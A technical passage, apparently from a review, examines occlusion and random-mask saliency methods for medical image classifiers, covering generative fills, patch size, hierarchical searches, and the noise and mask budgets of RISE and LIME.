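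Uzunova, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable explanations of black box classifiers applied on medical images*, adapted generated fills to diseased scans. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs an image, on healthy images only. Given a diseased scan, it should return the nearest healthy version, which supplies the pixels for the covered area. Unlike Chang and colleagues' networks, which receive only the surroundings of the hole, the autoencoder also receives the lesion and should leave it out of the reconstruction.

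Uzunova and colleagues got better results on retinal OCT images with macular degeneration and brain MRI scans with lesions than they did with four established methods. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, reports that the autoencoder beat blur and that a constant fill did worst, but that no method gave satisfactory explanations.

Newer work uses diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) describes a model that was trained only on normal mammograms and paints healthy tissue into boxes that experts have drawn around lesions. It is used there to create extra training images, but it could also fill the covered areas when making a saliency map. Users will often have to train their own model, because most of the studies in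 the review *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) deal with a single organ or type of disease.

### When the generator changes the findings

The main objection is that a generator can add or remove findings without the user noticing. A network trained only on healthy scans may erase a harmless scar or a pacemaker lead along with the tumour, and any of these removals may lower the score. The network may also generate tissue that looks diseased. Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, warn that fill methods designed for photographs, including generative ones, can add signs of disease or anatomically implausible tissue to a medical image.

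In *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation* (2025), researchers used an inpainting tool to clean up 200 children's hand X-rays, then estimated each child's bone age with existing software. After inpainting, the average error rose from 6.26 months to 19.55 months, even when they corrected for a consistent over- or underestimate. The software also mistook 85 girls' X-rays for boys'. The distribution of pixel brightness shifted too, so the tool may have changed more of each image than intended. Copying only the generated pixels under the patch into the original scan prevents changes elsewhere, but it doesn't make the patch accurate.

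A generator can also fail to remove the lesion. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes how a thin rim of an object left outside the mask can cause the network to redraw the object. Widening the mask by a few pixels helped prevent this, and the classifier's confidence then fell significantly. On a scan, a wider mask removes more of the healthy tissue around a nodule, so the map becomes less precise.

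Defenders of generated fills can fairly reply that simpler fills also create false findings. A black square on an OCT image, for example, can look like fluid. Chang and colleagues accept that their method can only be as good as its generator, but expect it to improve as generators do. Users can also test the generator directly. *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models* (2025) describes two tests on brain MRI. For scans with artificial lesions, the researchers check whether software outlines the same brain structures in the generated scan as in the true healthy one. For scans with real strokes, they check whether the generator has removed the damage. These tests are worth running, but a fill that looks right to a person can still affect the classifier.

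### Checking a fill on healthy regions

A user can check any fill by applying it where there is no disease and confirming that the classifier's score barely changes. Major and colleagues did this for a mammogram classifier, using an inpainting network trained on healthy scans. The classifier's AUC was 0.89 on the original images. It averaged 0.88 when they filled random holes in healthy tissue and 0.83 when they filled the masses. The drop of only 0.01 in healthy tissue is encouraging, but AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks the scans, so individual scores may have changed more than it suggests.

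*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses 452 chest X-ray cases to compare a black rectangle over the radiologist's box with one of the same size in a distant corner or at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. The mirrored position is usually the better control because it contains similar tissue, while a corner may contain only background.

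The check should include scans on which the classifier correctly detects disease, because a bias towards "healthy" is easy to miss on a scan the classifier already scores as healthy. The user covers many disease-free regions of these scans with patches of the intended size and records each change in log-odds. If 95% of these patches lower the log-odds by less than 0.4, a drop of 0.3 over a suspected nodule could be due to the fill alone, but a drop of 2 is unlikely to be.

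The user should also cover some known lesions, because a blur too weak to hide anything would pass the healthy-region check. If covering the same healthy spot lowers the score with several different fills, the classifier may really be using something there, such as a laterality marker.

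## Matching the patch to the size of the lesion

An occlusion patch works best when it is about the same size as the lesion, but the user often doesn't know the lesion's size in advance. A simple model shows how a mismatch affects the map.

### A square patch over a square lesion

Take a square lesion *L* pixels wide and a square patch *p* pixels wide that moves one pixel at a time. Assume that only the lesion affects the score, and that the score falls in proportion to the area of lesion covered, up to a full drop *D*. If the centre of the patch is *u* pixels to the side of the lesion's centre and *v* pixels above or below it, the drop is

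drop(*u*, *v*) = *D* × *o*(*u*) × *o*(*v*) / *L*².

Here *o*(*u*) is the width of the overlap in one direction. It is the smallest of *L*, *p* and (*L* + *p*)/2 − |*u*|, or zero if the last is negative.

If the user plots each drop at the centre of its patch, the map looks like a hill with a flat top. The hill is *L* + *p* pixels wide at the base and |*p* − *L*| pixels wide at the top, to within a pixel. Its height is *D* when the patch is at least as wide as the lesion, and *D*(*p*/*L*)² when the patch is narrower.

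For a 10-pixel lesion and a 40-pixel patch, the flat top measures 30 by 30 pixels. Every point on it has the same value, so a cut-off marks either all of it or none of it. The lesion fills 100 of those 900 pixels, which limits the IoU to 100/900, or about 0.11, even though this imaginary classifier uses only the lesion. The highest point could also be anywhere on the flat top, only a ninth of which is lesion. In a real scan, small artefact responses would determine where it falls.

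If the software averages overlapping patches, as MONAI does, the flat top becomes a dome that peaks at the lesion's centre. A cut-off at 93% of the peak would outline the lesion fairly well, with an IoU of about 0.79, but a cut-off at half the peak would mark an area more than 40 pixels across. The user would need to know the lesion's size already to know that 93% was the right choice.

A small patch on a large lesion produces only a weak response. With an 80-pixel lesion and a 10-pixel patch, the map has almost exactly the right shape, but each patch covers at most 1/64 of the lesion, so the drop is at most 1.6% of *D*. Artefact responses could easily be larger than that.

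A saturated score makes the drop even smaller. Suppose the lesion raises the log-odds from −4.6 to 4.6, which takes the probability from 0.01 to 0.99, and covering part of it removes a proportional share of that rise. A 10-pixel patch lowers the log-odds by 0.14 and the probability only from 0.990 to 0.988. A 40-pixel patch has 16 times the area but lowers the probability more than 50 times as much, to 0.909. If a quarter of the lesion is enough to produce the full log-odds of 4.6, no 10-pixel patch will change even the log-odds.

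### One patch for two sizes

The table gives the proportional model's results for both lesions, with each drop plotted at the centre of its patch. The IoU values assume the best possible cut-off for each lesion separately.

| Patch width | 10-pixel lesion: largest drop | 10-pixel lesion: best IoU | 80-pixel lesion: largest drop | 80-pixel lesion: best IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% of *D* | 0.78 | 1.6% of *D* | 0.99 |
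| 20 | 100% of *D* | 1.00 | 6.3% of *D* | 0.98 |
| 40 | 100% of *D* | 0.11 | 25% of *D* | 0.90 |
| 80 | 100% of *D* | 0.02 | 100% of *D* | 0.78 |

The 20-pixel patch seems to suit both lesions, but only if each has its own cut-off. If both are in one image with the same *D*, the small lesion is 16 times as bright on the map as the large one. A cut-off low enough to outline the large lesion, at about 3% of the map's maximum, marks an area 29 pixels wide around the small one and reduces its IoU to 0.12. A cut-off that suits the small lesion removes the large one from the map. An 80-pixel patch makes them equally bright but spreads the small lesion over an area 70 pixels wide.

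When the lesions are in different patients' scans, the user can set a separate cut-off for each scan, but the large lesion still produces only 6% of its full drop under a 20-pixel patch, which may be too little to stand out from the artefact responses. No single patch size therefore works well for a dataset with a wide range of lesion sizes, and an average over the whole dataset can hide poor maps for the smallest or largest lesions.

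### Patch sizes in clinical studies

Clinical studies seldom compare patch sizes. Zintgraf and colleagues show maps made with several patch sizes for one brain MRI slice from a patient with HIV, and suggest that doctors could adjust the size in an interactive display. They compare the maps only by eye. They hide values below 15% of the maximum for most patch sizes but below 10% for the smallest, so some of the visible difference may come from the cutoff.

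The mammography study *Explainable Breast Cancer Detection Using Hierarchical Multi-Scale and Edge-Aware Transformer Networks* ranks occlusion below Grad-CAM and a third method on an index that combines the classifier's confidence with the consistency of the maps. The study reports only one patch size, and a different size might have changed that ranking.

Other studies also use one size throughout. *Predicting 2-year time to progression in diffuse large B cell lymphoma* notes that the right patch depends on factors such as the size of the image or region of interest, then uses a block of 5 by 5 by 5 voxels for whole-body scans. Lymphoma deposits can vary greatly in size within one patient, so a second block size would have been particularly useful here.

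Sravani and Koppu used a 28-pixel patch for seven kinds of skin lesion. The largest drop in probability was about 0.6 for a vascular lesion but only 0.015 for a dermatofibroma, a harmless fibrous lump. They attribute the low values to subtle visual features. The lesion's size relative to the patch or a saturated score could also explain them, and repeating the scan with a 56-pixel patch would help to distinguish these explanations.

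*Exploiting Patch Sizes and Resolutions for Multi-Scale Deep Learning* provides some indirect evidence from mammograms, though its patches are the classifier's inputs rather than masks that hide part of an image. Patches 256 or 512 pixels wide worked best for small lesions, and 768-pixel patches worked best for large ones. Medium patches sometimes worked better than small ones even on small lesions, which suggests that the surrounding tissue helps the classifier. If so, a masking patch may need to hide a larger area than the lesion a radiologist would outline.

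Without such evidence, people tend to choose the patch by looking at the maps. *Grad-CAM* (2016) includes occlusion maps of photographs, made with a 35-pixel patch picked by eye. Yi and colleagues use 8 pixels but say that the best size differs from image to image, and suggest trying several to get a more intuitive picture. Choosing this way is risky on a medical scan, because a user who keeps changing the patch until the map looks right will tend to get the map they expected. If experts have outlined lesions in some of the scans, it is safer to take a range of patch sizes from those outlines before making any maps.

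### Scanning at several sizes

The simplest remedy is to repeat the scan with several patch sizes. This adds relatively few runs if the stride grows with the patch. On a 224-pixel image, with a stride of half the patch width, a 16-pixel patch takes 729 runs, a 32-pixel patch 169 and a 64-pixel patch 36. Adding the two larger sizes to the smallest increases the number of runs by only 28%.

A stride of one pixel takes far more computation. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which studies networks that predict how authentic people will judge an image to be, centred patches 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide on every pixel. That would take about 150,000 runs for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Making the maps for one image across 60 versions of the networks took around two hours, so the maps were left out of one of the planned consistency tests.

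Combining the maps is harder, because a larger patch usually causes a larger drop. The same study takes a plain average of the drops at the three sizes, although the 65-pixel patch has 469 times the area of the 3-pixel one. In the proportional model, the largest patch contributes 93% of the average at the centre of an 80-pixel lesion. For a 10-pixel lesion, the average peaks in the right place, but it is also nearly half as high as the peak across a surrounding square 55 pixels wide.

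Other ways of combining the maps have their own problems:

- **Taking the largest drop at each pixel** just returns the map from the largest patch, because a larger patch with the same centre always covers at least as much of the lesion.
- **Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1** gives every size equal weight, including a size that picked up nothing but artefact responses.
- **Dividing each drop by the area of the patch** is correct in the proportional model, but it exaggerates errors from small patches. An artefact response of 0.01 from a 3-pixel patch becomes 0.0011 per pixel. An 80-pixel lesion with a full drop of 1 gives only 0.00016 per pixel.

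Dividing the drop by the patch's area can still help estimate a lesion's size. At the centre of the lesion, the drop per pixel stays constant until the patch is as wide as the lesion, then falls. A saturated score would blur this turning point, so log-odds work better here than probabilities.

Another option is to run the healthy-tissue check separately for each patch size. If the limit is a drop in log-odds of 0.2 for 16-pixel patches and 0.8 for 64-pixel patches, a drop of 1 is five times the first limit but only 1.25 times the second. Dividing each drop by its limit puts all the sizes on a common scale, but the user has to know which areas are healthy. Showing the maps side by side, each with its own colour bar, avoids having to combine them.

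Rescaling the final map can also mislead. The authenticity study rescales its averaged map to run from −1 to 1, then treats positive values as support for the score and negative values as evidence against it. If the drops in score range from −0.1 to 0.5, a drop of zero becomes −0.67, so areas with no effect appear to count against the prediction. Dividing every value by the largest absolute value would keep zero at zero.

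### Hierarchical Perturbation

A hierarchical search starts with large blocks and uses smaller ones only where the large ones changed the score. In *HihO*, Monroe, Skidmore and colleagues (2020) proposed a version for medical images that was light enough to run on small connected devices. They say it can produce a map about a thousand times faster than ordinary occlusion.

Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, describe a similar method called Hierarchical Perturbation, or HiPe. On a 256 by 256 image it works like this:

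1. Start with an empty map and divide the image into a grid of 8 by 8 cells, each 32 pixels wide. (The number of cells per side is the base-2 logarithm of the image's shorter side, rounded up.)
2. Form blocks of 2 by 2 cells, so that each block is 64 pixels wide and overlaps its neighbours by half. There are 49 of them.
3. Fill one block at a time with its own average colour, run the classifier and add any fall in the score to the map over that block. Ignore rises.
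4. Find the mid-range of the map, which is the value halfway between its minimum and maximum.
5. Halve the width of the cells and form new overlapping blocks. Keep only those that contain a map value at or above the mid-range.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until no block passes or the blocks reach their smallest size.

Because the blocks overlap, at least one of them fully covers any lesion no wider than a cell. Cooper and colleagues give the smallest block as 4 by 4 pixels, but their stopping rule can be read as ending at 8 by 8 on an image of this size. Anyone looking for very small lesions should check which block size their software stops at.

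HiPe suits lesions of mixed sizes because the final map adds up the drops from every level. Large blocks pick up a wide area of disease that small blocks would barely affect, while small blocks locate a nodule more precisely. The search also saves many runs. Scanning the whole image with an 8-pixel patch and a 4-pixel stride would take 3,969 runs, compared with 49 for the first level of HiPe plus however many blocks pass afterwards.

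Cooper and colleagues tested HiPe on synthetic 256 by 256 inputs with a blurred bright spot in the centre, either 4 or 32 pixels wide. They used the sum of the pixel values in place of a classifier and compared the results with those of RISE, the random-mask method, at its default of 8,000 masks. HiPe gave better maps at both spot sizes with far fewer masks. Using the mean of the map as the threshold instead of the mid-range gave similar maps but needed more masks.

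This is a very easy test, though. Each input contains only one spot, so a small spot never competes with a large one. A sum can't saturate, and covering the 4-pixel spot lowers it by the same amount however large the block is. The test can't have used HiPe's standard fill, because replacing a block with its own average leaves the sum unchanged and would produce a blank map.

The speed claim has better support. Cooper and colleagues report that HiPe took about 0.95 seconds per image on two collections of everyday photographs, compared with 24 to 26 seconds for RISE and 53 seconds for an optimised-mask method. HiPe's hit rates were slightly lower than RISE's, at 54.6% against 55.6% on one collection and 85.6% against 88.9% on the other. They also show a HiPe map for a network that outlines immune cells on biopsy slides, but do not measure the map's accuracy.

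### Small lesions lost at the first step

The mid-range threshold rises with the map's highest value, so a weak lesion can fall below it at the first level. Suppose an X-ray contains a pocket of fluid and a small nodule. Each first-level block over the fluid lowers the score by 0.5, and each block over the nodule lowers it by 0.2. Away from the edges, four overlapping blocks cover every point, so the map reaches 2.0 over the fluid and 0.8 over the nodule. If the minimum is 0, the threshold is 1.0. HiPe then divides the blocks over the fluid but not those over the nodule. The nodule stays on the map as a faint area at least 64 pixels wide, although an ordinary scan with a 20-pixel patch would have shown it clearly.

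In general, a lesion in this position survives only if it causes at least half the drop that the strongest region causes. The requirement is stricter near the border. Under the published formula, only one first-level block covers the corner of the image, so a lesion there receives a quarter of the total it would receive near the middle. It would not survive even if it caused the same drop as the fluid.

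Large blocks can also hide the effect of a small lesion. If covering the nodule lowers the score by 0.2 but the same block also covers healthy-looking tissue that had counted against the disease, the score may not fall at all, and HiPe ignores any rise. Artefacts also make a nodule's effect harder to detect. When covering large blocks of healthy tissue changes the score by anything from 0 to 0.3, an extra 0.2 from a nodule is hard to pick out. If the strongest response is an artefact, the search will map it in fine detail, which can make it look more convincing than it would on a coarse map.

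Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that HiPe, like an ordinary occlusion scan, misses features that matter much more together than separately. If an image shows two pockets of fluid and either is enough for the model's prediction, HiPe could therefore miss both at its first level.

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) describes a search called h-Shap that handles this case better. It divides the image into quadrants and runs the classifier on all 16 combinations of visible and hidden quadrants. Each quadrant's Shapley value is its average contribution across those combinations. If two quadrants each contain enough disease for a positive result, hiding either one alone leaves the result positive, but each gets a value of 0.5. The search then divides every quadrant whose value is above a threshold. Following one lesion from a 1,024-pixel image down to a 32-pixel block takes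 five divisions, or 80 runs of the classifier.

With a threshold of zero, h-Shap should keep even a small lesion, provided the classifier can recognise it when the rest of the image is hidden. This is difficult because hiding three quarters of an image can cause large artefact responses. The researchers also tried a relative threshold, which keeps only the top 30% of regions at each level. It removed noise, improved accuracy and ran faster, but it could discard a weak lesion next to a strong one.

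The researchers tested h-Shap on blood smears of 1,200 by 1,600 pixels, using a classifier that detects one stage of the malaria parasite with over 99% accuracy. It located the infected cells more accurately than the other methods tested. The maps failed when the smallest block was only 5 pixels wide, because the classifier can't recognise an infected cell from such a small piece. A search can fail because its smallest blocks are too small as well as because its starting blocks are too large, and the researchers suggest trying several minimum sizes. Cells that lie across the border between quadrants can also cause errors, which they propose to reduce by shifting the grid and averaging the results.

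In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) also use a relative threshold, but add a second check. They start with 16 blocks and divide those whose effect exceeds a set fraction of the largest effect at that level. They then hide random combinations of regions 127 times and use regression to rank the areas the search left unexamined. This may recover a lesion that the search discarded, but only at the resolution of a 16 by 16 grid. They warn that the search may still miss relevant structures, especially when the evidence is redundant.

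On slides of lymph nodes containing tumours, the method needed a median of 176 runs and ranked tumour patches above normal ones with an AUC of 0.949. h-Shap had an AUC of 0.922, which was not statistically significantly different, and ordinary occlusion had an AUC of 0.625. These AUCs barely reflect how well a method finds small lesions beside large ones. If a slide has 1,000 tumour patches in one large deposit and five in a small one, missing the small deposit completely would lower the AUC by only about 0.005. Danese and colleagues' synthetic scenes have one target each, so they don't test this either.

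A user can check for a missed lesion by covering the strongest region the search found and running the search again on the altered image. In the X-ray example, the nodule would then have the largest effect and pass the threshold easily. This roughly doubles the number of runs, and it depends on a fill that removes the fluid without creating a new finding. It may not help when two lesions are so redundant that the first search finds neither, because finding them requires hiding several places at once.

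## Using random masks and deciding how many to draw

Random masks can hide two redundant lesions in the same run, but they add sampling noise to the map. A small lesion may need thousands of masks to stand out from that noise.

### How RISE makes a map

To make a RISE map of a 224-pixel image, Petsiuk and colleagues use these steps:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Set each cell to 1 (keep) with probability *p* = 0.5, and otherwise to 0 (hide).
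2. Enlarge the grid to 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, so that each cell is 32 pixels wide with soft edges.
3. Cut a 224-pixel square out of the enlarged grid at a random offset. This is the mask.
4. Multiply the image by the mask, run the classifier and record the score.
5. Repeat until there are *N* masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another.
6. Multiply each mask by its score, add up the results and divide by *pN*.

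The map value at pixel *u* is therefore

*S*(*u*) = (1/(*pN*)) Σᵢ *f*(*x* ⊙ *m*ᵢ) *m*ᵢ(*u*),

where *m*ᵢ is the *i*-th mask and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel.

The random offset shifts the grid so that cell borders don't always cut through the same parts of the image. A border that cuts through an object makes the object harder to recognise. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, calls this feature slicing. In a photo of several goldfish, a border through the most important fish made a different fish look most important.

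*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, if we ignore the masks' soft edges, *S*(*u*) estimates the average score over all masks that leave pixel *u* visible. A pixel with no effect therefore gets the overall average score, not zero. Suppose an X-ray shows two pockets of fluid, and the score is 0.9 if either is visible and 0 if both are hidden. With *p* = 0.5, the map value is 0.9 over both pockets and 0.675 elsewhere. An occlusion scan that covers one pocket at a time would miss both, because the score stays at 0.9 while the other pocket is visible.

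Petsiuk and colleagues report that RISE scored better than a sliding patch on everyday photographs, with a deletion area of 0.108 against 0.142 (lower is better) and an insertion area of 0.727 against 0.662 (higher is better). RISE used 8,000 runs per image and the sliding patch used 441, so some of the gain may come from the extra runs. When Sakowicz repeated the RISE test, the deletion area was slightly better but the insertion area was only 0.658, and Sakowicz could not find the cause.

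### Noise from a constant score

Suppose the score is *c* whatever the mask hides. The map should be flat, but the formula gives *cK*/(*pN*), where *K* is the number of masks that happened to keep the pixel. *K* has a mean of *pN* and a standard deviation of √(*Np*(1 − *p*)), so the map value has a standard error of

*c*√((1 − *p*)/(*pN*)).

With *c* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.5, this is 0.0056 for 8,000 masks and 0.022 for 500.

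If a lesion fills one cell and raises the score by 0.02 when visible, pixels in the lesion average *c* + 0.02. Background pixels average *c* + 0.02*p*, because the lesion is also visible in a share *p* of their masks. The lesion stands out by only (1 − *p*) × 0.02, or 0.01. With 500 masks, the noise is more than twice that. Even with 8,000, the brightest of the 48 background cells will typically be about 0.012 above the background average by chance, so the map's highest point may well be in healthy tissue.

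These figures are for masks with hard edges. If the score rises in proportion to the lesion's brightness, soft edges reduce the noise by a third, to 0.0037, but the contrast by more than half, to 0.0044. A real classifier's score may not rise in proportion. In a small test on 50 photographs, Sakowicz found that 40% of the original brightness was enough to restore the correct class to first place in 90% of cases.

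### Dividing by actual visibility

RISE divides by *pN*, the number of times a pixel should be visible on average. Dividing by the number of times it actually was visible removes the constant-score noise:

*S*′(*u*) = Σᵢ *f*(*x* ⊙ *m*ᵢ) *m*ᵢ(*u*) / Σᵢ *m*ᵢ(*u*).

If every score is *c*, this is exactly *c* at every pixel. The change takes no extra runs, and a user who has saved the masks and scores can apply it afterwards.

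The remaining noise comes from differences between the scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of *σ*, a background pixel differs from the average score with a standard error of about *σ*√((1 − *p*)/(*pN*)), which is the earlier formula with *σ* in place of *c*. For *σ* = 0.05 and 8,000 masks, the standard error is 0.00056, so the lesion's contrast of 0.01 is easy to see.

The correction helps less when the image also contains something with a large effect. If a second lesion adds 0.4 to the score when visible, *σ* is at least 0.2. At *σ* = 0.2, the noise is 0.0022 with 8,000 masks, but with 500 it is 0.0089, almost as large as the small lesion's contrast. This may partly explain why Petsiuk and colleagues found RISE maps noisier when objects varied in size. Drawing more masks reduces this noise too.

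### LIME: fitting all the regions together

LIME can separate the small lesion from the large one because it estimates the effects of all regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a version for images:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Grey out a random set of superpixels and run the classifier. Repeat this many times.
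3. Give each altered image a weight *π* that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model *g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*z*ⱼ, where *z*ⱼ is 1 if superpixel *j* is visible and 0 if it is grey. Choose the coefficients that minimise the sum of *π*(*f* − *g*)² over the altered images.
5. Colour each superpixel according to its coefficient *w*ⱼ.

Ribeiro and colleagues keep only a fixed number of superpixels in the model, while *GLIME* (2023) describes a version that keeps them all and penalises large coefficients. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images.

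If each superpixel is visible half the time and all images have equal weight, a coefficient has a standard error of about 2*s*/√*N*, where *N* is the number of images and *s* is the standard deviation of the linear model's residuals. For the two lesions that add 0.4 and 0.02, with *s* = 0.05 and 1,000 images, the small lesion's coefficient is about six times its standard error. In a RISE map with the same number of runs, its contrast would be only about one and a half times the noise, even after the visibility correction.

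This advantage depends on the linear model being roughly right. In the example where either of the two pockets of fluid is enough for a score of 0.9, an equally weighted fit gives each pocket a coefficient of 0.45, with a constant of 0.225. The model then predicts 1.125 for the intact X-ray, which is impossible for a probability. Giving much more weight to nearly intact images pushes both coefficients towards zero, which is the same misleading result as covering one pocket at a time.

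The superpixels also need to fit the disease. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that image noise can change how superpixels form and their size, and therefore which areas LIME marks as important. A hazy opacity without a clear border could easily fall in the same superpixel as healthy lung. *LIMEcraft* lets users draw the superpixels by hand, but this helps little when they need the map to find the lesion. LIME's coefficients can also change with the random seed.

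### Cell size and the number of masks

In a RISE map, even a tiny lesion appears as a spot about 1.4 grid cells wide at half its peak value. On a 7 by 7 grid over a 224-pixel image, that is 46 pixels, or about 8 cm if the X-ray shows 40 cm of the body. Drawing more masks reduces the noise in the spot but does not make it narrower.

Smaller cells sharpen the map, but each one covers less of the lesion. If a lesion 32 pixels wide adds 0.02 to the score when fully visible, and proportionally less when partly hidden, it fills four 16-pixel cells, and each stands out a quarter as much as a single 32-pixel cell would. The noise per cell stays the same, so making each smaller cell equally clear takes 16 times as many masks. The table shows how many masks make each lesion cell stand out by three standard errors. It assumes hard-edged cells that line up with the lesion, *p* = 0.5, and scores with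 a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Grid | Cell width | Contrast per cell | Masks needed, standard RISE | Masks needed, dividing by actual visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 32 pixels | 0.01 | 22,500 | 225 |
| 14×14 | 16 pixels | 0.0025 | 360,000 | 3,600 |
| 28×28 | 8 pixels | 0.0006 | 5.8 million | 57,600 |

Averaging the map over the whole lesion recovers some of the loss, so halving the cell width takes only four times as many masks, but the user must already know roughly where the lesion is. The loss is worse if the classifier responds only when the whole lesion is visible, because only one mask in 16, on average, leaves all four 16-pixel cells visible. In that case, each cell stands out by 0.00125.

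Experiments on photographs show broadly the same trade-off. Sakowicz found that grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side gave maps that settled quickly but were imprecise, while grids with more than 12 gave noisy maps unless there were over 10,000 masks. These limits are rough because the detailed search of settings used only two photographs.

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, argue that no method of analysing the scores can fully avoid the problem. Each run gives limited information about which regions matter, and finer regions leave more possible answers to rule out. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 superpixels from 50, so identifying the 3 important ones takes log₂(19,600), or 14.3 bits of information. If the user splits every superpixel into four, the same area covers 12 superpixels out of 200, and identifying them takes 62.4 bits. That requires more than four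 times as many runs, even if each run is as informative as before. The limit applies to identifying every important region exactly, and finding a rough location takes less information.

#### Large lesions and the share of the image to keep

Small cells can also make a large lesion hard to detect. If a pocket of fluid fills nine cells, and the classifier gives a score of 0.9 as long as any of them is visible, a mask with *p* = 0.5 hides all nine only once in 512 draws on average. The contrast between the fluid and the background is then 0.0018, which is below the noise level of 0.010 for standard RISE with 8,000 masks. Lowering *p* to 0.1 raises the contrast to 0.35 and the noise to at most 0.030.

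Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, found a similar effect in photographs. They made three RISE maps of each of 1,000 photographs, using 32,768 new masks for each map. With the standard grid and *p* = 0.5, the three maps agreed closely enough to meet their cut-off for only 389 photographs. They chose the cut-off themselves, so the exact number means little. In one photo that failed, which showed several goldfish, they suggest that half the image nearly always contained at least one fish, so the score stayed high under most masks. The maps of that photo agreed when *p* was lowered to 0.1.

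A low *p* also has risks because it hides most of the image. Sridhar and colleagues found that missingness bias depends strongly on how much is covered, and a small nodule may be unrecognisable without the lung around it. Sakowicz recommends keeping 20% to 50% of the cells. For a single lesion with a fixed effect and a roughly constant score, keeping 50% gives the best contrast-to-noise ratio.

#### Checking whether there are enough masks

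The user can split the masks into two random halves and make a map from each. Half the typical difference between the two maps estimates the noise in the map made from all the masks. If the suspected lesion stands out by only one or two times that amount, the user should draw more masks before interpreting it. This check needs no extra model runs, but it detects only sampling noise and can miss an artefact response that appears in both maps.

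### Getting by with fewer masks

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* reports that RISE needs thousands of model runs per tissue slide. The masks don't depend on each other, so several processors can share the work, but the total computation stays the same.

Replacing masks that hide the whole image can save runs, because these masks give no information about where the important parts are. On a 4 by 4 grid with *p* = 0.125, about 12% of masks are like this. Sakowicz replaced them, and the maps settled about 2.5% faster on average. On a 7 by 7 grid with *p* = 0.5, such masks almost never occur, so replacing them has no benefit.

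Sakowicz also replaced the square cells with irregular polygons. On 50,000 photographs, this improved the deletion area by about 7% to 8% and the insertion area by about 1%, but slightly lowered the hit rate. In a smaller test with larger cells, all three improved, so irregular shapes may be more useful when the budget allows only a coarse grid.

Other methods get more information from each run. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the score involves each region, including its interactions with other regions. To test how quickly the maps settled, the researchers compared each method's maps from fewer runs with its own map from 10,000 runs. The Sobol method did better than RISE with half as many runs, which shows that its maps settle faster but not that they are more accurate. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual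 Attribution* (2026) describes a 2022 method that measures the statistical dependence between masks and scores, and says it is also more efficient than averaging masks.

### Restricting the masks to one region

Another way to save effort is to alter only the part of the scan expected to contain the target. In *XAI-CLIP*, Alzubaidi, Ammar and colleagues (2026) tried this with a network that outlines organs on abdominal CT and MRI slices, so their maps explain how the network outlines an organ, not how it detects disease. With 2,000 masks on a 7 by 7 grid, RISE maps of the whole slice were often diffuse. The researchers then used a second model, trained on images and text, to locate the organ, and altered only the pixels in that region.

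The evidence that this restriction improved the RISE maps is weak. Alzubaidi and colleagues describe the restricted maps as more stable, and the time per slice fell from 1,040 to 753 seconds on one computer. But the maps' overlap with the organ stayed below 0.1 with and without the restriction (it is printed as "> 0.1" in the results table, which seems to be a misprint). Both kinds of map were also darkest over the organ and brighter around it, which contradicts the paper's description elsewhere of the restricted maps as giving more importance to the organ's interior.

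The researchers suggest that the network relies on tissue around the organ. In the restricted maps, the formula may also make this tissue look important. A pixel outside the region is visible in every mask, so dividing by *pN* gives it the average score divided by *p*. With *p* = 0.5, that is twice the average score, even if the pixel has no effect. Dividing by each pixel's actual visibility fixes this, but the formula can't explain why the whole-slice maps had the same pattern.

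Restricting the masks to a region assumes that the region contains everything the user wants to know about. If a pneumonia classifier relies on a laterality marker and the masks cover only the lungs, the marker stays visible in every run and can't show up on the map. Once the software stretches the colours, small changes inside the lungs may look like a convincing explanation. The restriction can also make localisation look better than it is. If a lesion covers 2% of an image, a random point hits it 2% of the time. That rises to 8% if the point must fall within a region that contains the lesion and covers a quarter of the image.

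The region also has to be in the right place. In Alzubaidi and colleagues' tests, the model that located the organs had a Dice score (an overlap measure from 0 to 1) of 0.64 for the liver but only 0.24 for the spleen and 0.16 for the pancreas. A region that misses most of the pancreas would also miss most lesions in it.

Before restricting the masks to one region, the user can hide that whole region and run the classifier once. If the score stays high, the classifier can make its prediction from the rest of the image, so the masks should cover the rest too. A fall in the score is less conclusive, because the classifier may be responding to the artefact created by hiding such a large area.

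## Searching for the best mask instead of sliding a patch

The search for an optimised mask uses the classifier's response to each mask to decide how to change the next. The final mask can cover a region of any shape, or several separate regions, because the search measures their joint effect on the score. When either of two pockets of fluid is enough for the diagnosis, the search attributes the full drop in the score to a mask that covers both.

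Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, describe optimised masks as a way to address two problems with the sliding patch, which depends on patch size and fails to detect features that work together. The drawbacks they list for optimised masks are that the user has to choose weights to balance several goals, and that the search may lower the score by creating artefacts while leaving the real evidence in place.

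### Meaningful Perturbation

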